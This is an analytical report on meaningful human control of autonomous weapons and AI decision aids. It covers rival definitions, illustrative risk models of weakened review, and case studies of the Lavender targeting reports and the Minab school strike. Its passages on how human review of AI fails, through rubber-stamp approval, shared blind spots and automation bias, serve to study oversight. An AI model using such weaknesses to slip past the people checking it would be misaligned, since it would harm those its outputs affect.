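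Neither condition guarantees good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which is why she is guilty. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven choose the public's traffic rules over a driver's personal interpretation of them. They add that engineers can satisfy the condition by changing the car's surroundings, so a car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

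### Four conditions for an overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the individual overseer, whose main purpose they take to be reducing risk. In their view, she is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

| Condition | What the overseer needs | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | Her stop button doesn't work |
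| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know what to do | She has a few seconds to understand a warning |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available action and carry it out | Watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that her mind wanders |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | A racist overseeing university admissions overrides high rankings of people of colour |

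The first three conditions make the overseer morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that a 2025 seminar of specialists in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science adopted the same four conditions. This is weak confirmation, because Langer and Sterz helped write the original paper and presented it at the seminar.

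"If and only if" also overstates what the conditions establish. Each condition is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. A knowledgeable and conscientious overseer can still miss the error that matters. Checking the conditions can show what might be wrong with an overseer's position, but finding her catch rate requires counting the errors she stops.

### The American phrase

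The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" makes the standard depend on the situation, so a commander can argue that very little human involvement is appropriate in a fast battle. "Judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control", because a person can judge a situation without being able to change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a United Nations research paper that calls judgement the more passive of the two. "The use of force" is also broader than "individual attacks".

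Under this wording, a commander would have exercised judgement over the use of force if she studied a region, decided that a weapon would perform well there, and released it to find and attack targets all day with no means of recalling it. But under Article 36's standard, she would lose meaningful control when the weapon began a second attack that she had not considered.

The flexibility is needed because a level of human involvement that suits a bombing raid would make a defence against incoming missiles useless. Ekelhof (2018), a legal scholar writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compared how different parties spell out the rival phrases. She found many parallels and concluded that the parties disagree mostly about marginal cases. Her conclusion fits most weapons in use at the time, which an operator aimed at a particular target. The day-long mission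 is a marginal case, but greater autonomy makes such missions possible.

### Five hard examples

The table applies each standard to five arrangements. The verdicts on the commander in the second and third columns follow the authors' arguments. The other verdicts apply the authors' definitions, and some are open to dispute.

| Arrangement | Control over each attack (Article 36's approach) | Tracking and tracing | Four conditions | American phrase |
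|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a chosen target | Yes | Yes, if it follows the right thing | Yes, until launch | Yes |
| Air defence in automatic mode within set limits | Yes, for a short engagement | Yes, if the limits suit the surroundings | Over the mode, but not each shot | Yes |
| Approver with twenty seconds per case | Only if the case is simple | Possibly, through somebody else | Only if the case is simple | Unclear |
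| Informed approver who will be dismissed for refusing | Apparently yes | Yes, but the superior has the control | Depends on the approver | Apparently yes |
| Commander who controls only the plan | No | Possibly | Over the plan, but not each engagement | Yes |

An article on the legal website Just Security considers a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range. It concludes that she has meaningful control, even though everything she knows comes from sensors, because she has chosen one target, her information is current, and she acts deliberately. If she can't recall the missile, she can no longer affect the outcome after launch. That matters little if the flight lasts thirty seconds, but much more if the weapon circles for hours. A missile that simply follows the hottest object in view may also switch from the enemy aircraft to an airliner.

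**Automatic air defence.** Suppose a ship's crew switches an anti-missile gun to automatic for twenty minutes, and it fires at anything that approaches above a certain speed. Article 36's 2013 paper gives the usual defence of such systems, that operators understand the sensors and control where and for how long the systems run, but criticises British doctrine for not explaining how to set those limits so that they ensure meaningful control. On an empty sea, almost anything that meets the gun's criteria will be a missile, which is what the crew means to shoot down. Near an airport, the same limits might let the gun fire at aircraft. The crew can turn the mode off but has no time to stop a particular shot, so it oversees the twenty-minute period rather than each interception.

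The pilot's case shows that a person can keep control under a short deadline if there is enough time for the necessary check. Twenty seconds may be enough to recognise a tank on open ground but not to discover that an intelligence file lists one man's phone under another man's name. An approver who can't make the necessary check does not meet Roff and Moyes' second premise and lacks epistemic access.

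Tracking and tracing may still be satisfied, because they need only one suitable person somewhere along the chain. If the system responds to the right reasons, and the officer who introduced it understands it and accepts responsibility, the operation can count as under meaningful human control even if the approver contributes nothing. The officer's earlier choices are then the safeguard, and the number of approvals does not measure how good that safeguard is.

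Suppose the person approving a strike has the full file, an hour to decide and a working refusal button, but her superior dismisses anyone who presses it. Roff and Moyes do not include freedom to refuse in their list of elements of meaningful human control, so she seems to meet their standard. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that only seem to change something from options that are real but unattractive. Refusing would stop the strike, so it is a real option, and on a strict reading she keeps her causal power and self-control. The threat affects her intentions by giving her a conflicting interest, which Sterz and colleagues count as a reason an overseer may not do the job properly.

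Suppose she values avoiding a wrong strike at 1,000 units, hitting a legitimate target at 10 and keeping her job at 300. The threat raises the chance of error above which she refuses from about 1% to about 31%. She can identify doubtful cases as well as before, but she now approves nearly all of them. A braver colleague in the same job would still be effective, but an organisation that can't choose who will be on duty can't rely on having one there.

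One could argue instead that the threat takes away her self-control. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse people, though losing a job is a milder threat than death. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an example from philosophy in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or see them all shot. Responsibility traces back to the captain. Likewise, the approver's superior understands the system and gets what he wants from it, so the organisation has control. But the approver gives no protection against a superior who wants the wrong thing.

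Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a disagreement between Roorda and Asaro over whether a commander may plan an operation and leave each engagement to autonomous weapons. Roorda argues that NATO's targeting procedures provide enough human control, because a commander who follows them will use these weapons only where they will behave as she intends. Asaro replies that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roff and Moyes agree with Asaro, because the law requires precautions for each attack.

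Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's requirement in principle but doubt that Roorda's procedures are enough in practice. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether her staff can deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A procedure that requires her to assess all this does not ensure that she can. She might manage it for a stretch of open sea, but hardly for a town where people move about all day.

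### Vagueness and impossibility

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. A government could therefore commit to it without changing what it does. Article 36 argued in a 2016 paper that "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague, and that "meaningful" is a placeholder for details that states must negotiate. The law of armed conflict already contains a comparable standard. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to their military advantage, and no formula determines what counts as excessive.

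The reply justifies starting a negotiation with a vague word, but not ending with one. States or deployers can define the word by setting limits an inspector can check, such as a maximum area, a maximum duration, a minimum time per case and a person who must authorise each attack. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, like speed limits, and would need to differ between an empty sea and a city.

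An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that a new requirement to gather information about a target and a weapon's effects would be redundant because the law already requires combatants to do this. That seems correct about information, but Article 36's answer concerns what counts as an attack, the unit to which the duty applies. If autonomy allows armies to broaden that definition, a commander can comply with every existing rule while judging less and less of what happens.

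Others doubt that anyone can meet the standard. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), also on the ICRC's blog, argues that people can't keep up with the interfaces, the amount of data or the speed of such weapons, and that this leaves less and less room for moral agency. If so, the standard still holds, and it implies that armies should not use those weapons, or should restrict them to tasks where a person can still understand what they will do.

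### Control by a whole organisation

Ekelhof also argues that meaningful human control is not the best way to describe the human role, because abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces work. In an air strike, for example, analysts select the target, lawyers review it, planners choose the bomb, and the pilot may see only coordinates. Asking whether the pilot has meaningful control overlooks most of the people who had some control over the strike.

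The objection counts against judging a system by its final operator, but it is compatible with most of the accounts. Roff and Moyes expect different people to act at different points, and tracing can lead to any of them. The risk is that every participant relies on another. An analyst may pass on a doubtful target because a lawyer will review it, while the lawyer assumes the analyst has verified the facts. Tracing addresses this by requiring one person with both understanding and responsibility. However, a designer who left the project years ago could meet that requirement without being able to stop anything today, so an organisation that wants to prevent harm also needs somebody who can intervene in time.

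### When the machine is more reliable

Human control may make results worse, as it did on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. Whether to keep it in that case depends on why one wants it. For Sterz and colleagues, the purpose is to reduce risk, so an overseer who increases risk is not effective, and the deployer should change or remove her role. Article 36 argues that laws address human beings, who can be asked to justify a decision and punished for it, and that a machine that imitates the result is not applying the law. This argument does not depend on how well machines perform, so someone who accepts it may prefer human judgement even if it causes more deaths. That position is coherent, but its supporters should say how many additional deaths they would accept.

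A system's measured reliability also depends on the test conditions. The wolf classifier would have looked excellent in any test with the usual backgrounds. A person who knows what a wolf is can notice that the picture shows a husky, if she looks at the animal and not just the label. This is a good reason to keep people involved where conditions may change, but not to have them confirm thousands of routine outputs.

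Sterz and colleagues describe a system in which software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the software decides. If it has several, a person chooses among them. People restricted in this way were more accurate on certain tasks. But in up to 5% of cases the set doesn't include the right answer, and a person who must choose from it can't correct the mistake. For a decision that could start a war, the person would need the option to reject every answer.

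### What an approval button proves

None of these accounts treats an approval button as proof of control, and two of them developed partly in response to people who did. The objection that a button proves nothing is right, but it applies to the label "meaningful control", not to these accounts. The harder problem is that the conditions for meaningful control are difficult to observe, because an inspector can see a button and a training certificate but not whether the approver understands the case or would dare to refuse.

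People may notice when they lack meaningful control. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Asking approvers how they see their role could therefore reveal a problem early. But feeling in control doesn't prove that they are, and confident approvers may miss as much as doubtful ones.

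A better test is to plant errors and count how many the approver stops. An approver who catches 90% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row, so she must catch at least 29 without a miss to support a claim, with 95% confidence, that she catches more than 90%. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. For the approver who fears dismissal, the test works only if she believes that the recommendation is genuine and that she will lose her job if she refuses it.

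## How less oversight changes the probability of catastrophe

An organisation that deliberately plants errors in its review process can measure what share its reviewers catch, then estimate roughly how much a change in oversight matters. For example, a company that runs a national power grid might use software to recommend when to disconnect a region to protect the rest of the network, with engineers checking each recommendation. A wrong disconnection would usually leave one city without power for an evening. In rare cases, it could spread into a national blackout lasting weeks, with hospitals and water pumps out of action.

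### A model with invented numbers

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real grid.

Expected catastrophes per year = high-stakes decisions per year × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × chance that an uncaught error becomes catastrophic

Suppose the company makes 200 such decisions a year, the software is wrong in 1% of them, engineers catch 90% of the errors, and 1 in 1,000 uncaught errors becomes catastrophic. The software then makes 2 errors a year, an average of 0.2 get through, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.02%. If the company lets the software make 2,000 decisions a year and the hurried engineers catch only half of the errors, 10 errors get through each year and the risk rises to 1%.

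| Arrangement | Decisions | Error rate | Catch rate | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 200 | 1% | 90% | 0.02% |
| More decisions, weaker review | 2,000 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| The same, with five times fewer errors | 2,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| The same, with fifty times fewer errors | 2,000 | 0.02% | 50% | 0.02% |

The risk grows fiftyfold because there are ten times as many decisions and the share of errors that gets through is five times as large. When the catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, the share of missed errors rises from 10% to 50%. The software's error rate has to fall by a factor of fifty to keep the risk at its original level. If it fell by only a factor of five, the company would still be running ten times its original risk.

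The 1 in 1,000 is the hardest number to defend, because it combines the probabilities of several steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces a path from an initial failure to its spread, failed intervention, and failed recovery, and argues that each step needs its own evidence. Suppose an uncaught error has a 10% chance of spreading, engineers have a 10% chance of failing to contain it, and repairs have a 10% chance of taking too long to prevent mass death. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 1,000. But the company may have cut the jobs of the engineers who would contain a blackout. If their chance of failing rises to 50%, the 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200, and the yearly risk under weak review is 5% instead of 1%.

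Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and other factors together in one universal equation, because different routes to disaster work differently. The grid model covers only errors that somebody could have caught. It leaves out a gradual loss of control through many decisions that each seemed correct.

Kroll and colleagues criticise organisations for multiplying small failure probabilities for individual components, often taking the manufacturer's word for them, and then dismissing the risk because the result is tiny. Accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost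 two shuttles in 135 flights. It is therefore safer to use the model to compare two arrangements than to estimate the risk of either. The fifty-to-one ratio holds whatever the true value of the last term, provided it is the same in both cases.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

A company might have three reviewers check every decision. If each misses 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 10% still get through.

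Real reviewers probably fall in between. For example, they may all miss a few errors because they rely on the same faulty sensor. The table shows the share of errors that gets through if each reviewer misses 10% in total, including these shared misses, and their other misses are independent.

| Errors invisible to every reviewer | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Four reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
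| None | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and share a blind spot covering 1% of errors, together they miss about ten times as many as they would if their misses were independent, and a fourth reviewer with the same blind spot hardly helps. This is a common-cause failure. The company can test for it by planting the same errors for all its reviewers and comparing which ones each of them misses. Two reviewers who each miss 10% should both miss about 1% if they are independent. If they both miss 6%, the second reviewer catches only 40% of the errors the first one misses, instead of 90%.

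Adding a mediocre human reviewer can therefore stop more errors than adding another excellent program. Suppose the three reviewers are AI systems built on one model, and all miss the same 1% of errors. A fourth copy lowers the share of errors that gets through from 1.07% to 1.01%, while an engineer who catches a random half of what the others miss lowers it to 0.54%. She loses this advantage if she relies on a summary written by the same model, or follows its recommendation out of automation bias.

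The same problem can arise between deployers. Suppose 100 grid companies in different countries each have a 1% chance of a serious software failure in any year. Together they average one failure a year. If their systems are unrelated, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 13 million. If all 100 use one model and always fail together, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that every grid fails at once. The average is still one failure a year, but a country whose neighbours have also lost power can't borrow electricity or repair crews from them. No company would discover this by testing its own reviewers, since each would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

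Ordinary software has already caused simultaneous failures across many institutions. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals around the world. Most of them recovered within days. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that shared AI models could likewise make failures correlated across essential institutions, but they don't estimate how strongly. Sharing a model also lets a developer who finds a fault repair it for everyone.

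### When removing a person lowers the risk

The model so far includes people only as a filter for the software's errors. But people also cause disasters, and they sometimes stop a machine from preventing one. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

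To include cases in which a reviewer turns a correct output into a dangerous one, let *e* be the software's rate of dangerous errors, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *h* the share of all decisions in which this happens. The rate of dangerous errors is *e* × (1 − *c*) + *h* with her and *e* without her. Removing her lowers the risk if she creates more dangerous errors than she stops, which is when *h* is greater than *e* × *c*.

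If a company's software gets 1% of decisions wrong and a human reviewer catches 90% of those errors, the company is better off without her only if she introduces errors into more than 0.9% of decisions. If new software makes one-fiftieth as many errors and she catches half of them, that threshold falls to 0.01%, or one decision in 10,000. A reviewer who was valuable with the old software could therefore do more harm than good with the new software, even if she is no worse at her job.

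This assumes that her errors do as much harm as the software's, but that depends on what happens when she refuses a recommendation. If refusing a disconnection only delays maintenance, she can refuse many correct recommendations and still be worth keeping for stopping one that would have blacked out the country. But when a short circuit threatens the network, protective equipment has to cut off a line within a fraction of a second, so waiting for her approval would allow the damage the equipment is meant to prevent.

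The effect on risk also depends on who would otherwise have made the extra decisions. Going from 200 to 2,000 decisions looks dangerous if the other 1,800 are new. But suppose regional staff used to make them without review and got 3% wrong. Those 54 errors a year would have carried a 5.4% risk of catastrophe, so handing the work to weakly supervised software would reduce the total risk from about 5.4% to 1%.

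Experiments offer little help in estimating *h* for catastrophic decisions, because averages such as Vaccaro and colleagues' don't distinguish small errors from fatal ones.

### Perrow, Sagan and the high-reliability school

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, argues that safeguards can create new kinds of accident because they make a system more complicated. Adding an alarm or another reviewer could therefore do harm. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

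Perrow argued that when a system is both interactively complex and tightly coupled, small failures eventually combine into a large one before people work out what is happening. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another with little slack, so nobody can pause the process or try something else. Perrow called such a failure a normal accident because it follows from the system's structure, even if it happens rarely.

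He also thought that the two properties require conflicting kinds of management. Tight coupling needs central control and rehearsed responses, while complexity needs people on the spot who can use their own judgement.

PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note on Perrow's book for people who work on patient safety, summarises his view as being that a major accident becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". This combines two claims. The first is that any constant yearly risk adds up, so even 0.02% a year makes a catastrophe likely over tens of thousands of years. The second is about whether a safeguard can reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.02%, which matters more to a deployer. The accidents Perrow describes are also often smaller than the catastrophes this report considers. *Book Review*, an account of his work on Ohio University's website, quotes his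 definition of catastrophic potential, which includes the ability to kill hundreds of people in one blow.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Their approach became known as high-reliability theory.

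The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. The lack of any accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but Sagan found a series of close calls, including some to which safety measures had contributed, and organisations that had hidden or explained away their failures. In later work, he described three ways extra safeguards can backfire: they can introduce common-cause failures, each person may do less because somebody else is also checking, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. The third would happen if the grid company hired a second team of engineers and used them to justify ten times as many decisions.

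Neither side has shown whether safeguards help on balance. Some of the high-reliability successes had slack that was missing from Perrow's worst cases. For example, an aircraft carrier's crew can send an approaching plane around for another attempt, and air traffic controllers can keep planes waiting. Sagan's close calls show that safeguards sometimes cause trouble, but to establish that they raised the overall risk, he would also have had to count the accidents they prevented.

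In Perrow's terms, human approval has an advantage over another automatic check because it can make a fast system wait. Taking the engineers out of the grid's decisions would remove this slack and so tighten the grid's coupling. Replacing them with two more AI reviewers would add complexity without restoring the slack, and a person who approves everything within three seconds wouldn't restore it either.

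### What experts estimate

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts how likely different AI risks are to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can revise their answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

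MIT FutureTech's survey asked participants how likely each of 24 risks was to cause five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among the five levels. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

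| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average estimate was at least 10% over five years for 18 of the 24 risks. A 10% risk over five years is about 2% a year, twice the grid company's risk under weak review. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, says most established risk management frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable. The estimates are a good reason for concern if they are roughly right, but they may be far too high.

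Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Some also seem to have misremembered the scale. One participant defended a high rating for fraud by writing that losses already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", but the threshold was $100 billion. Because financial losses alone can count as a catastrophe, an estimate of 20% does not mean a 20% chance of mass death.

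Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, although one of them defined catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from differences between the forecasters.

We also cannot add up the risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks that Saeri and colleagues studied overlapped completely, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk. They did not ask for a joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

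None of the survey's questions varied how much people supervise AI. Participants ranked overreliance on AI, the risk closest to automation bias, only 20th for severity, though it came eighth when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. They expected pragmatic measures to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by almost half, but the survey didn't define those measures, so it is unclear how much of the reduction they attributed to human review.

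### Near misses as evidence

Experts have to rely on judgement because there are too few catastrophes to estimate the risk from, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Under weak review, with a yearly risk of 1%, the grid company has a 61% chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe. Under careful review, with a yearly risk of 0.02%, it has a 99% chance, which is only 1.6 times as high. The company would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show, with 95% confidence, that its risk was below 1% a year, and its software would change many times before then.

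Near misses provide more data. In the model, careful review lets one error through every five years, while weak review lets through ten a year. The company could notice that change within months. But counting errors doesn't measure the last term of the model, the probability that an uncaught error becomes catastrophic. Ten uncaught errors a year mean a yearly risk of 10% if 1 in 100 becomes catastrophic, 1% if 1 in 1,000 does, and 0.001% if only one in a million does. Nuclear regulators try to address this by estimating how close each incident came to damaging the reactor core. These estimates require a model of the remaining safeguards, so hidden dependence is a problem here too.

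The count of near misses also depends on what people report. If engineers fear punishment, reported near misses may fall while the danger rises, and a company that encourages honesty may look worse than its rivals. Even an accurate report is ambiguous, because a near miss is evidence both that something went wrong and that something prevented the disaster. NASA saw damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger and came to treat it as acceptable because the shuttles had returned safely. Kroll and colleagues cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who called this the "normalization of deviance". The record will always look reassuring about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

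Near misses are more useful for finding faults than for estimating rates. Kroll and colleagues recommend critical self-evaluation after each one. An engineer who discovers that three alarms all depended on one sensor can install another sensor without knowing whether the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million.

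## Human approval in AI-assisted targeting

In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham about Lavender, software that scored residents of Gaza on how closely they resembled known militants. According to Prospect, the army used it to designate nearly 37,000 Palestinians as members of Hamas. Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had checked a sample of the results and found about 10% of them wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

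If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people the software marked were not militants. Checking that a target is male would reveal the mistake if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man who shares a militant's name or uses his old phone. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours. At ten minutes per name, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, or less than eight working weeks for 20 officers. A large army could spare 20 officers, so lack of time doesn't fully explain such a short check.

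The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second and 10% figures come from unnamed officers and have no independent confirmation.

### The school in Minab

More is known about a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war the United States and Israel launched against Iran. Missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. The fullest account of the day is The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, later identified 157 of the dead, including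 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials put the total at about 175. Just Security describes three impacts on the compound, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had reportedly moved pupils for safety.

The building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) used satellite images to date the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found a play area visible by 2017. The school had a website and was active on social media, according to Military Times. But American target records still listed the building as a military facility.

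An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation recounted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency then passed the target to Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, according to New York Times reporting cited by Gizmodo.

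### What the software and the reviewers did

Central Command planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analytics company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence in one display, suggests and ranks targets, and recommends weapons. It also uses Anthropic's model Claude, though accounts of Claude's role differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Military Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts legal justifications. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he didn't know whether the military had used Claude to select targets in Iran.

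None of these accounts shows that Maven proposed the school as a target. Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, think the compound was a "deliberate target", which planners prepare in advance. They think it probably came from a list the military had compiled over decades. If they are right, the mistake was made before Maven helped to put the target in the plan for the first day.

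Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target at several stages, and confidence in the military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express's summary of a Bloomberg investigation. Each group had a different question. A lawyer, for example, would ask whether the law allows an attack on a naval facility, and it usually does. But everyone relied on the same label, so one wrong entry could make every review wrong. This was a common-cause failure among people who mostly had real expertise and the authority to object.

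Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as reported in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. That was probably true at Minab, where there was a human in the loop, but no one caught this error.

### Why 86 seconds is not the review time

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, and several teams could work at once, so people could have had more time for each decision than the 86 seconds War on the Rocks assumes.

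Albergotti's sources say reviewers would have looked over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who worked 12 hours a day for two days and checked every target on a list of 1,000 would have had an average of about 86 seconds for each.

| Reviewers | Total hours | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | about 7 minutes |
| 20 | 480 | about 29 minutes |
| 100 | 2,400 | about 2 hours 24 minutes |

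If five people had to review each target in turn, each would have had a fifth of that time. Central Command has not published the number of reviewers, so we can't tell which row is closest.

There is better evidence that planners were in a hurry. Bloomberg's sources said that the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that staff took hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts and that Maven cut much of that work to minutes. These times are for assembling the lists, and staff may have spent longer checking individual targets.

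### Cuts to civilian protection

After an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian harm. About 200 people worked on it, according to ProPublica, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. They were supposed to map where civilians lived and worked before a campaign, and to update the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

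Pete Hegseth's Pentagon dismantled most of the programme in 2025, around 90% of it according to former staff who spoke to ProPublica. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the military refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. By October 2026 the Center had seven staff, according to a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from the civilian-harm teams had reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

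Ten specialists working five ten-hour days could have spent half an hour checking each of 1,000 targets, while one specialist could have spent only three minutes on each. Half an hour is enough to look at a recent satellite image and search for a building's name online. Under the abandoned plan, the specialists would also have started months before the war, when the orders to plan a campaign probably went out.

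They might still have overlooked the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Center until he lost his job in the cuts, told the Associated Press that officials knew the no-strike list was out of date while he was there. The entry for the school was wrong throughout the programme's best-staffed years. Critics of the programme had argued that the laws of war and normal targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders too cautious. Minab is evidence against the first claim, because the target was approved under the normal procedures.

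### Did AI cause the error, or could it have prevented it?

Albergotti's sources blame the people who maintained the target list. They say AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can compare far more images and documents than a human analyst. They add that even an internet search would have found the school. Unnamed officials had earlier told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause, according to Gizmodo. These sources spoke in March, months before accounts of the investigation's findings became public.

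Information that could have prevented the strike existed, but Maven might not have found it. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for an automated comparison of old and new images, but Albergotti's sources don't know whether anybody did. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. That test doesn't show whether Maven would have found the information, because recognising a truck in an image is a different task from noticing that a database entry contradicts a map.

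Bloomberg reported that investigators later took a less favourable view of AI's role, counting over-reliance on it among the causes, along with old intelligence and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes Palantir's reply that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

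These accounts are compatible. Some people could have kept bad records, and others could have trusted the software to find the mistakes even though its maker had never promised that it would. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of the entries on a list are out of date and reviewers believe Maven flags 80% of those. They would then give an unflagged entry about a 0.4% chance of being out of date. If Maven doesn't check for this, the chance is still 2%. Among 1,000 unflagged entries, reviewers would expect about 4 to be out of date, when the number would be about 20.

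This resembles an error of omission. But Palantir's denial doesn't settle whether Central Command's staff had good reason to expect an alert, which depends on their training and what the display showed. A deployer that doesn't tell reviewers which checks a system performs has helped create the problem.

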